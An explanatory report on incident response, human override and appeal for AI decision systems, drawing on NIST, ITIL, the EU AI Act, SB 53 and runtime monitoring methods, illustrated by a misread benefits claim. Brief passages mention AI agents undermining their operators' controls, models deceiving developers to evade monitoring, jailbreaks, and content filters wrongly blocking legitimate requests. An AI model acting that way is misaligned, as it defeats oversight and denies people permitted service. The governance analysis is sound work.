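# Incident Response, Human Override and Appeal for AI Systems

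## Where incident response, override and appeal come from

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or inform decisions need a way to deal with decisions that turn out wrong. Incident response is the organised handling of an event in which a system causes harm or departs from acceptable operation. Staff detect the fault, stop it from doing further damage and restore service. An override is a decision by an authorised person inside the organisation to disregard, change or reverse a single output. An appeal is a request by an affected person that someone reconsider an outcome. These processes are older than AI. Incident response developed in the departments that run computers and defend them against attack. Override and appeal have more mixed origins, many of them in banking and administrative law.

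Suppose a public agency uses software to assess housing benefit claims by comparing each claimant's declaration with tax records. The software refuses a part-time cleaner's claim because it treated her annual earnings as monthly. A caseworker who checks her payslips can override the refusal the same afternoon, if the agency gives caseworkers that authority. If no caseworker checks, she can appeal once the refusal letter arrives. An official then re-examines the evidence and decides whether the refusal should stand, which is called adjudication.

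Incident response would start with the software. Someone would notice that refusals had doubled since Monday's update. Engineers would then switch off the income check, return to the previous version and look for the error in the new one.

The override corrects the decision on the cleaner's claim but doesn't stop the software from misreading the next one. If the engineers only repair the software, her claim stays refused unless someone lists the affected claims and reopens them.

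### The pairing in NIST's Playbook

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, names incident response, override and appeal together in its advice on AI. It published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the framework into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered outcomes for organisations to pursue as they see fit. An online companion, the Playbook, provides commentary, suggested actions and references for each outcome. Both the framework and the Playbook are voluntary.

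In its commentary on Govern 1.5, NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for that function, describes incident response and "appeal and override" as "commonly used processes in information technology management" that enable "real-time flagging of potential incidents, and human adjudication of system outcomes". A flag is a signal, from a monitor or a person, that an output or a pattern of outputs may be wrong or harmful. The Govern 1.5 outcome itself covers ongoing monitoring, periodic review and the division of roles, and does not mention incidents or appeals.

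In seven suggested actions, NIST advises organisations to write an incident response policy for AI systems, or confirm that their existing policy covers them, and to decide who is responsible for monitoring and response. It also advises them to give affected people a way to report negative impacts, contest problematic outcomes and opt out. The list includes appeal under the name "recourse", but none of the actions covers which staff may override an output, or how.

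Outcome Manage 4.1 in NIST's *Manage* lists appeal and override among the mechanisms of a monitoring plan for systems already in use, along with user input, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management. Its nine suggested actions range from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to sharing near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) with incident databases. None mentions appeal or override, so an organisation could carry out all nine and still have no procedure for either.

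A neighbouring outcome, Manage 2.4, covers the power to bypass, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. NIST advises organisations to set thresholds for using that power in advance and to preserve evidence afterwards. Deactivating the income check takes it out of service for every claimant, whereas an override changes the answer on one claim, though people sometimes call both "overriding" the system.

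NIST is revising the framework, as its *AI Risk Management Framework* page confirms, and a notice on the Playbook pages states that the agency will update them afterward. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a companion profile on AI in critical infrastructure. No draft of the revised framework appears to be public as of early November 2026, so the 2023 text and its commentary remain in use.

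### How IT departments handle incidents

Much of the vocabulary of IT incident management comes from ITIL, a handbook of good practice that the British government began to compile in the 1980s and that companies in many countries later adopted. ITIL covers IT as a set of services that staff rely on, such as email, payroll or claims systems. In ITIL, an incident is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality.

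Work on an incident begins with a ticket, a numbered record of who reported the fault, what they saw, who is now responsible for it and what has been done so far, so that a colleague on the next shift can take over. Service desk staff give the ticket a priority based on impact and urgency. Impact is the extent of the damage, usually measured by the number of users or the amount of business affected. Urgency is how soon a delay starts to cause harm. A claims system that stops an hour before the weekly payment run scores high on both. A formatting error in next year's statistical return can wait, even if it affects every office in the country.

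If the first person to handle a ticket cannot resolve it, they escalate it. The ticket may go to a specialist who knows the database, or to a manager with the authority to take a system offline. At night and at weekends, alerts go to the on-call engineer, who has agreed to be reachable and to respond within a set time. Security teams use much the same tools. In its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, NIST recommended an issue tracking system, a list of on-call and escalation contacts in other teams, and several channels for reporting suspected incidents, including at least one that is anonymous.

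Incident handling aims only to restore service. If engineers can get claims moving again by going back to last week's version (a rollback), they do that and close the incident, even if nobody yet knows why the new version failed. Finding the cause is part of problem management. A problem, in ITIL's sense, is the cause of one or more incidents, and its record may stay open for months after service has returned. The repair is a change, meaning any addition, alteration or removal that could affect a service. Changes go through assessment, testing and approval, usually with a plan for undoing them, because a careless repair can easily cause another incident.

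The cleaner's refused claim fits this scheme badly. The software was running and responded at its normal speed, but its answer was wrong. If a caseworker raises a ticket, it concerns one result for one person, so its impact is rated low and its priority probably is too, although the claimant may lose her home because of the refusal. The fault is recognised as a problem when someone connects that ticket with forty others like it. This way of setting priorities makes sense for an engineer with a queue of faults and a service to protect, but a claimant who appeals is entitled to an answer however few other people share her difficulty.

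### The security lifecycle

Computer security teams developed their own version of incident response, and the Playbook's references are to this version. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance on it from a first publication in 1991 to Special Publication 800-61 in 2004, which NIST revised in 2012 and 2025. The Playbook still cites the 2012 revision.

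In that revision NIST divided the work into four phases:

1. Preparation, in which the organisation sets up and trains a team, acquires tools, and chooses safeguards that keep the number of incidents down.
2. Detection and analysis, which is necessary because some risk remains whatever the safeguards.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery. Containment stops an incident from doing further harm, eradication removes its source, such as malicious software, and recovery returns the affected machines to normal use.
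4. Post-incident activity, in which the organisation reports on the cause and cost of the incident and on the steps that should prevent another.

The order is not strict. A team clearing malicious software from one machine often goes back to detection to check whether the infection has reached others. Much of the advice is practical. NIST suggested, for example, that teams keep a "jump kit", a portable case with a laptop, forensic software and blank media, and that they avoid borrowing from it between incidents.

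Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that guide with a different sort of document, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, because incident response had changed. When NIST drew the four-phase cycle, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. A team that writes up its lessons only at the end may therefore do so too late, so the revision recommends that responders often share a lesson as soon as they identify it.

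The new edition, which Nelson and colleagues published in final form on 3 April 2025, also drops the detailed descriptions of response techniques. These vary so much between organisations, and change so often, that the writers no longer thought it feasible to keep them current in a single static publication. They instead organise their recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Improvement, a category within Identify, collects lessons from all six functions. The table sets the old phases beside the new functions, and its last column applies each phase to the faulty income check.

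| Phase in the 2012 guide | Functions in the 2025 revision | Applied to the income check |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Deciding who may switch the check off; keeping the previous version ready |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, Identify (Improvement) | Noticing the rise in refusals and confirming that the software misreads earnings |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover, Identify (Improvement) | Switching the check off, correcting the code, reopening the refused claims |
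| Post-incident activity | Identify (Improvement) | Recording the cause and deciding what to change |

The revision also spreads the work over more people. Nelson and colleagues still give the central role to incident handlers, who verify that an incident has occurred, collect evidence, limit the damage and look for root causes. Lawyers, press officers, the owners of the affected systems and outside contractors also take part. Senior leaders may reserve the most drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service, for themselves. An incident response policy should therefore set out who has the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, how staff estimate severity, and what any contractor may do on the organisation's behalf. The same question about an outside company's authority arises when an organisation runs an AI system supplied by another company.

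However, the last column of the table applies the guide outside its scope. Nelson and colleagues address only adverse cybersecurity events. They take their definition of an incident from a 2014 US statute, under which an incident is mainly an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The definition also covers violations of law and of security policy, and a lawyer might try to argue that this includes an unlawful refusal of benefit. But the guide's examples all involve attackers who flood a website with traffic, steal credentials or deploy ransomware. Nelson and colleagues did not have in mind an income figure misread by software that nobody has tampered with. Definitions of an AI incident, which have to cover such cases, vary.

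In slides from May 2026, Nelson gives a security professional's view of the roles AI can play in a security incident. AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deception (a more convincing phishing message, or a decoy that defenders set out for intruders), or a force multiplier for either side. He notes that an attack on an AI system meets the working definition of an incident shared by NIST's guide and the response playbook of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, but that using AI to deceive does not. His categories don't cover an AI system that does its ordinary job badly without having been attacked.

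NIST has since acknowledged the gap. It held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 and published a report of the findings that autumn. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the report, puts attendance at more than 400 and lists an update of SP 800-61 among the areas for future work. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order.) The report is broader than the guide and covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks.

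According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The cleaner's case would belong in Part B, the less certain of the two, and the road map sets no deadline for either. In the workshop report, as MeriTalk quotes it, NIST warns that traditional response lifecycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. One concern among participants was that automated attacks and failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may unfold faster than human responders can react. These warnings are in tension with the Playbook's 2023 advice, which allowed an organisation to just confirm that its existing incident policy applied to AI.

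ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes a narrower set of ten voluntary practices that the three agencies issued in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training and evaluation. The agencies drew on the 2025 revision of SP 800-61, so the security lifecycle is already a template for at least some incidents that no outside attacker caused.

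### Whether appeal and override are IT practices

For the passage in Govern 1.5, NIST cites its 2018 cybersecurity framework and its 2012 incident handling guide, both of which it has since updated. They amply support the statement that incident response is common in IT management. They are weak evidence for the other half of the sentence, because both concern the security of computer systems and neither gives guidance on reviewing decisions about people. Security work does involve human judgment, since handlers decide whether an alarm is real and leaders decide whether a service should stay up, but these decisions are about the condition of a system. Whether the cleaner qualifies for housing benefit is a different sort of question and needs different evidence.

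IT departments have some practices that resemble appeal and override, the closest probably being the spam quarantine. A filter holds incoming messages that it classifies as junk. The recipient can look through the held messages and either release one or ask an administrator to release it. The administrator may also add the sender to a list of trusted addresses so that the mistake does not recur. This process has most of the elements of appeal and override: an automated classification, a flag from someone it affects, a human decision, the reversal of one output and a correction to the system.

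The likeness has limits. The recipient is a colleague whom the filter is meant to serve, and the administrator has no reason to withhold the message, whereas a benefits agency reviewing its own refusal has a budget and an earlier decision to defend. The recipient can also see what the filter held and judge it at a glance, while a refused claimant may not know which figure the software got wrong. The sender, who is in effect the person being judged, often never learns that the message was held and has nobody to ask.

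Exception requests are a weaker parallel. An employee whose laboratory equipment cannot run the required security software asks the security team to exempt it. Someone with the authority to accept the risk grants the request, often for a fixed period, and records the reason. This is somewhat like an override, because a person decides to depart from the standard outcome. But the employee accepts that the rule covers her equipment and does not claim that anyone made a mistake, whereas the cleaner complains that the software applied a sound rule to the wrong number.

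Override in the fuller sense has a longer history in lending. Loan officers have for decades approved applicants whom a scoring model would reject, and US supervisors expect banks to track these decisions. Elsewhere in the Playbook, NIST repeatedly cites SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, and the corresponding handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It cites neither under Govern 1.5, where they would arguably have supported the word "override" better than the two cybersecurity documents do. More recently, the OCC's framework for bank examiners (2026) covers AI in credit decisions and other business, with sections on human-in-the-loop controls and on extending model risk management.

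The only reference under Manage 4.1 also suggests an origin outside IT management. NIST cites a 2020 paper by Navdeep Gill, Patrick Hall and two co-authors on a machine learning workflow that focuses on interpretable models, explanation and tests for discrimination. Hall also co-wrote an article on fair lending that NIST cites under Govern 1.1. This is slight evidence, and not enough to trace the phrase to one person. But it fits the view that "appeal and override" came into the Playbook from people who build and check decision models, including credit models, rather than from people who run service desks.

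The main source of appeal is administrative law. Long before software was involved, people who were refused welfare could ask a tribunal or a hearing officer to review the decision. Administrative law also supplied the features that make an appeal effective, which the spam quarantine does not need: a right to know the reasons, a time limit, and a reviewer who did not make the first decision.

NIST may have meant only that IT staff often reverse what a system has done at a user's request, and in that loose sense its statement is true. That is not much help to an agency about to start using its benefits software. The agency's IT department can supply a ticket queue, an on-call rota and a tested way to restore the previous version, and most of that will carry over to the new system. The department is unlikely to have a rule on which caseworkers may reverse a refusal, or a reviewer independent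 of them, so the agency will have to look to lenders and tribunals for models of both.

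## What counts as an AI incident

IT staff usually judge a service by whether it is running. The benefits software that refused the cleaner's claim was running, and only someone who knew what she earned could find the fault.

Often nobody can tell at the time whether an AI system's output is wrong. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Many AI systems also make a predictable share of mistakes even when they work as designed. A model that is right 95% of the time gets 5,000 of every 100,000 cases wrong, and engineers would not open a ticket for each one. An organisation therefore has to decide which wrong outputs count as incidents. Most definitions use harm as the test, but they differ on what kind of harm counts, how serious it must be and whether it must already have happened.

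### Four definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states that sets common policy standards, settled its definition in May 2024. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

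- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms an "AI hazard". It therefore excludes near misses from its definition of an incident but tracks them as hazards.

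The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports that anyone can submit and its editors review. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". "Near harm" covers near misses, and "alleged" lets the editors accept unproven cases. McGregor (2026), who directs the database, explains the choice of the word "incident" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. "Accident" and "malfunction" left out intended harm, "vulnerability" and "hazard" did not describe events, and "crash" and "recall" were too specific.

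Legislators have defined narrower terms, because a legal duty depends on them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
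- serious harm to property or the environment.

Near misses do not count. A breach of fundamental rights does count, even if no injury or financial loss follows from it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, defines a "critical safety incident" by four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if death or bodily injury results
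- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 includes only one kind of near miss, because only the deception clause applies before anyone has come to harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. It also quotes the clause on model weights with property damage among the qualifying results, which the wording in Sidhu and colleagues omits. The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopted California's definition.

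### Errors, hazards, complaints and vulnerabilities

An error is a wrong output, whatever its consequences. The benefits software made an error when it treated annual earnings as monthly. If a caseworker had corrected the refusal before the letter went out, the error would have been a near miss. It became an incident, in the broad sense, when the cleaner went without money she was owed.

"Hazard" has two meanings in this literature. The OECD uses it for an event. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it in the older safety-engineering sense, for a condition of the system that exists before anything happens. They also call such conditions issues or flaws, and reserve "incident" for events, whether near misses or harm events. In their usage, the faulty income check was a hazard from the moment engineers installed it, even when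 nobody was applying.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body set up by large AI developers, gives two examples in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026): jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and the poisoning of training data. A vulnerability may exist for years without an incident. Incidents can also happen without an attacker, as the harm caused by the income check shows.

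A complaint is evidence of an incident, but the person making it may be mistaken. Many incidents produce no complaint, because people don't know that software made the decision or assume that it was right. An organisation that counts only complaints will therefore miss some incidents and count others that never happened. An appeal can also succeed when there was no incident, for example when a claimant supplies a document that she left out the first time.

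### NIST's two categories

NIST held its 14 May 2026 workshop partly to explore definitions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into two categories. "AI under attack" covers cases where an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example by stealing the model or planting instructions in the text it reads. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that arises without such a compromise. The paper's examples include a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and a system that fails while running critical infrastructure.

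The two working definitions set different thresholds. An attack counts as an incident once it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but misuse or malfunction counts only if it "caused harm". So a faulty update that engineers withdraw at the last moment is not an incident, even though an intrusion that defenders stop just as late is one. Security teams have long treated close calls as part of their work, and the proposal extends that practice to attacks on AI but not to AI's ordinary failures.

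Raunak and Cihon also suggest that NIST might count only certain harms from misuse and malfunction, for instance those affecting national security and public safety. A wrongly refused benefit claim would then count as neither a misuse nor a malfunction incident.

McGregor offered the same workshop three types of incident instead of two: security incidents, misuse (intended harm) and accidents (unintended harm). He argued that misuse becomes a security matter wherever the provider has set guardrails, because someone has defeated a safeguard if a hosted model serves a request it is not supposed to serve. The line between misuse and attack therefore depends partly on the provider's rules, and the same request could be a security incident at one company and permitted use at another. He also noted that companies cooperate fairly readily on security, while accident records are both useful safety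 data and possible evidence in a product liability suit. Governments use a great deal of AI themselves, so they have their own reason to collect accident reports.

NIST has since published its report on the workshop and, with two other agencies, the ten practices on AI agents that undermine their operators' controls. It does not appear to have adopted a final definition. It was also preparing an AI profile on cybersecurity. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that an official expected the profile that summer. NIST still has no guidance written for agencies whose deployed software simply makes bad decisions.

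### Four difficult cases

The table applies the four definitions to cases that decision systems commonly produce. The entries follow from the wording of each text and are not rulings by a regulator or a court.

| Case | OECD | AI Incident Database | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refused loan | Only if it breaches a protective law or harms property | Eligible, if someone reports it | Only if it breaches a fundamental rights obligation | No |
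| Defensible refusals, skewed by group | Yes, if the skew is unlawful | Eligible | Yes, if the skew is unlawful | No |
| Unlawful rule, correctly applied | Yes, if the rule violates protected rights | Eligible | Probably, on the same condition | No |
| One fault in a thousand deployments | Depends on the harm; may be one "series of events" | Eligible; one entry or many | Depends on the harm; counting unsettled | Only at catastrophic scale |

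Suppose a bank's model misreads an applicant's salary and refuses her a loan. She has suffered a loss, but she had no right to the loan, so the refusal alone is not obviously a breach of anything. A lawyer could still argue that the misread salary is a serious incident, because EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. If a regulator accepted this, almost any factual mistake about a person would qualify. The underlying difficulty, according to Gomez and colleagues, is that before a company can use the fundamental rights clause as a trigger, it has to list all the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of infringement in data it holds.

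Group skew is harder to notice. Each refused applicant has some weakness in her file, and a reviewer who opened any one file would uphold the refusal. Yet the model turns down women far more often than men with the same repayment history. The harm is in the pattern, which the OECD definition can cover because it includes a "series of events". Whether the skew is an incident under the AI Act depends on whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination. The lender may try to justify it, so it may take months to establish that there was an incident to report. The skew also has no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms of this sort "standing conditions". Start dates, and deadlines counted from them, do not suit such harms.

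In the unlawful-rule case, the software does exactly what the agency specified, so a service desk would close the ticket as "working as designed". The OECD's definition still applies if the rule violates protected rights, because it covers harm from a system's use as well as its malfunction. The AI Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" leaves room for the same reading, although the Act never defines "incident" on its own. The case for calling this an AI incident is weakest on causation, because clerks working by hand would have applied the same rule, and the software added only speed and consistency. The AI Act also places the reporting duty on the provider (the organisation that builds or supplies the system), which may have had no part in writing the rule. Going back to last week's version would not help, since that version applied the same rule.

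Finally, a supplier's faulty update to a tenant-screening model could lead a thousand landlords to wrongly reject two or three people each. No landlord would have reason to suspect more than bad luck. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm spread across many deployments of one model. How incidents are counted can determine whether anyone acts. SB 53's catastrophic threshold, for example, refers to a single incident, and the law has no provision for adding related ones together. AI law could borrow from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires financial firms to combine related IT incidents that share a root cause.

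Gomez and colleagues built that step into eight criteria for escalating incidents internationally, and tried the criteria on ten cases. Five cases led to escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. Two of the five, a wave of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm among chatbot users, qualified only because the criteria allowed assessors to group many small harms. The researchers chose the cases and tested their own scheme, so the result is weak evidence of how often existing laws miss such harm, but it does show that the counting rule can change the outcome. For the screening model, one record for the repair and a separate list of every rejected tenant would serve both purposes.

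### Reporting and response

The FMF distinguishes incident response from incident reporting. Response starts as soon as someone identifies an incident, and it involves internal teams and the people affected. Reporting means formally notifying a public authority afterwards, within a set period, that a qualifying incident has occurred. The information normally flows one way. The FMF also separates both from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange knowledge about threats and weaknesses.

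Most incidents in a benefits office need a response but not a report. The FMF warns against assuming that a reporting mandate can replace the ability to respond. Sending a form to a regulator would not help the cleaner, for example, if the income check stayed on.

The two processes can also interfere with each other. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. An engineer who wants to correct the code should therefore first preserve the faulty version and its logs.

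### Deadlines, and which duties apply in December 2026

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, suspicion of a causal link is enough and the deadline is 10 days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The screening model case might qualify as a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't have all the facts may submit an incomplete report and finish it later.

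| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15, 10 or 2 days | Applicable on paper, probably without practical effect |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
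| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The entry for Article 73 is uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it began to apply on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. The most natural reading is that no provider can owe an Article 73 report until those rules apply. The recital that explains the postponement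 does not address this point, so a cautious provider may want legal advice.

Many existing systems will have even longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so an EU benefits agency could run its present software for more than three years before the software has to meet those requirements. Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will also receive reports from the providers it alone supervises, such as a company whose product runs on its own general-purpose model.

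The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. It published a draft for comment with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), dated 26 September. No final version appears to be public.

The duties for the largest general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, unaffected by the delay, and require providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and frontier developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services or, when life is at immediate risk, to an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred, according to her office. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives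 the starting date.

In December 2026, these laws apply to a few companies that develop very capable models. A bank or benefits agency with faulty decision software probably has nothing to report under them, though it may have duties under data protection or financial law.

### How broad the definition should be

Supporters of a broad definition want to learn from events before they injure anyone. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for this reason, and Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would require reporting of all incidents and near misses. The case for a broad definition is strongest when the company that observes an event will never observe the harm. For example, a developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights, but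 any attack that uses them will happen elsewhere, perhaps months later. World Health Organization rules similarly require governments to report even a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see how many people fall ill. A broad definition also covers harms that seem trivial individually but are serious in total.

But a company also needs to know on the first day whether the reporting period has begun. If every mistake with some potential for harm is an incident, a system with 5,000 expected errors produces 5,000 arguable reports, and officials have to find the serious ones. Short deadlines make this worse because companies submit guesses. The FMF therefore recommends precise definitions and enough time for thorough analysis. It also advises against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

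The FMF's members would bear these duties, so its advice is not impartial. But Wei and Heim find a related conflict in nine safety-critical US industries, where reporting systems rarely both teach lessons and hold companies to account. People who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. This evidence favours a broad definition for internal records and voluntary schemes, and a narrower one wherever a penalty is attached.

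Present laws define incidents narrowly, but they seem to draw the line badly in one respect. Under SB 53, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only after someone is hurt, even though such thefts are rare and easy to recognise. Gomez and colleagues propose a short list of such events that would trigger an immediate report, which would capture the most dangerous precursors without requiring a report for every close call.

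A list of dramatic events would not help the cleaner, whose loss is small but real, and shared by others. For harm like hers, Gomez and colleagues suggest a practice from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. A benefits agency could similarly log each refusal that its caseworkers reverse, and treat an unusual rise in reversals as the incident.

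## How possible incidents are flagged while a system runs

A rise in reversed refusals is a slow signal because caseworkers have to open the files, find the errors and record their corrections before anyone can count them. By then, some claimants have gone weeks without money. Automated checks can raise a flag much sooner, sometimes before the decision takes effect, but they rely on less evidence. Someone still has to triage each flag, which means deciding whether it points to a real incident and, if so, how serious it is and who should deal with it.

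### Checks on a single output

The earliest check applies to a single output before anyone acts on it, and its simplest form is a rule. The benefits agency could compare the monthly income the software used with the figure the claimant declared, and hold any refusal where the two differ by more than half. This would have stopped the cleaner's refusal, because the software overstated her income twelvefold. It would also hold the refusals of people who really had under-declared their income, so a caseworker would have to review each one. A narrower rule could hold only refusals where one figure was exactly twelve times the other. That would raise few false alarms, but an agency that had foreseen this fault would have corrected the software instead.

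Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a more elaborate check for software that scores job applicants. One version, "inline mode", holds a flagged rejection for a person to review before it becomes final. It works as follows:

1. The hiring software scores an applicant and compares the score with a threshold.
2. The audit program makes a copy of the application in which sex, race, age group and any close stand-ins for them take the values of the favoured group. Skills, experience and qualifications stay the same.
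3. The hiring software scores the copy.
4. If one score is above the threshold and the other below it, the program flags the decision and lists the characteristics that moved the score most.
5. A reviewer decides whether a flagged rejection should stand.

Barach tested the method on purpose-built classifiers, not on a live hiring system. The main one used US census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful application. One record scored 28.1 and was rejected, but it scored 66.3, enough to advance, once the program neutralised the protected characteristics. Such rejections made up 0.9% of the 14,653 test decisions, about 130. A team that reviewed the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would have found 55% of these rejections, compared with 6% for a team that picked cases by group membership.

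These figures are less impressive than they look, because they follow partly from how the method defines harm. It counts a rejection as harmful if the substitution reverses it, then ranks decisions by how much change the same substitution produces. The figures also don't show that the rejected people deserved to advance.

The check also misses discrimination that works through apparently legitimate factors. In the census test, the classifier selected women at about 8% of the rate for men. Correcting every flagged decision raised this only to 45%, because education and working hours were correlated with the protected characteristics. The usual US legal test requires 80%. The check would also not flag an applicant whose degree the software had misread, because both copies would contain the same mistake.

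Holding a decision for review delays it. A job applicant can usually wait another day for an answer, but a tenant behind on her rent may not be able to. An agency that holds refusals therefore needs a deadline for reviewing them and a rule on whether to pay in the meantime.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Rules work well on numbers and form fields. A system that writes text, such as a chatbot that answers claimants' questions, usually needs a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers run these checks in layers. Fast filters screen each prompt and response as it passes. Slower classifiers then use more computation to re-examine the flagged exchanges, because speed matters less at that stage. Other monitors periodically search accumulated logs for failures that the fast filters may miss.

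A classifier can recognise some types of text fairly well, such as insults or bank account numbers. It is much worse at detecting a false statement in a polite paragraph, such as the wrong deadline for an appeal. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, list three ways to detect such errors. A developer can ask the model to judge its own answer, train a second model on examples that people have labelled, or ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. They considered none of these cost-efficient or fully effective. Repeated questioning can miss an error because a model that has the rule wrong may give the same wrong answer every time.

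Classifiers can also cause incidents. Malfunctioning content filters were the main symptom in 3.8% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues studied at Microsoft. Some filters let harmful text through, and others blocked legitimate requests. Users may never learn why a filter blocked their question, so wrongful blocking can easily continue until someone complains.

### Drift in a stream of decisions

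Some faults are visible only across many cases, such as when refusals for excess income double in a week. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. If more self-employed people start to apply for housing benefit, the data have drifted. If parliament raises the income limit and nobody updates the software, the claims look the same as before, but the right answers to some of them have changed. A change in the data is easier to monitor because engineers can detect it without knowing the right answers.

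A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the people whose records went into a scoring model. An analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now with the share in a baseline period:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the baseline share in band i, aᵢ is the current share, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all bands. The index is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. The table uses invented figures to illustrate the index for the incomes that the benefits software assessed before and after the faulty update.

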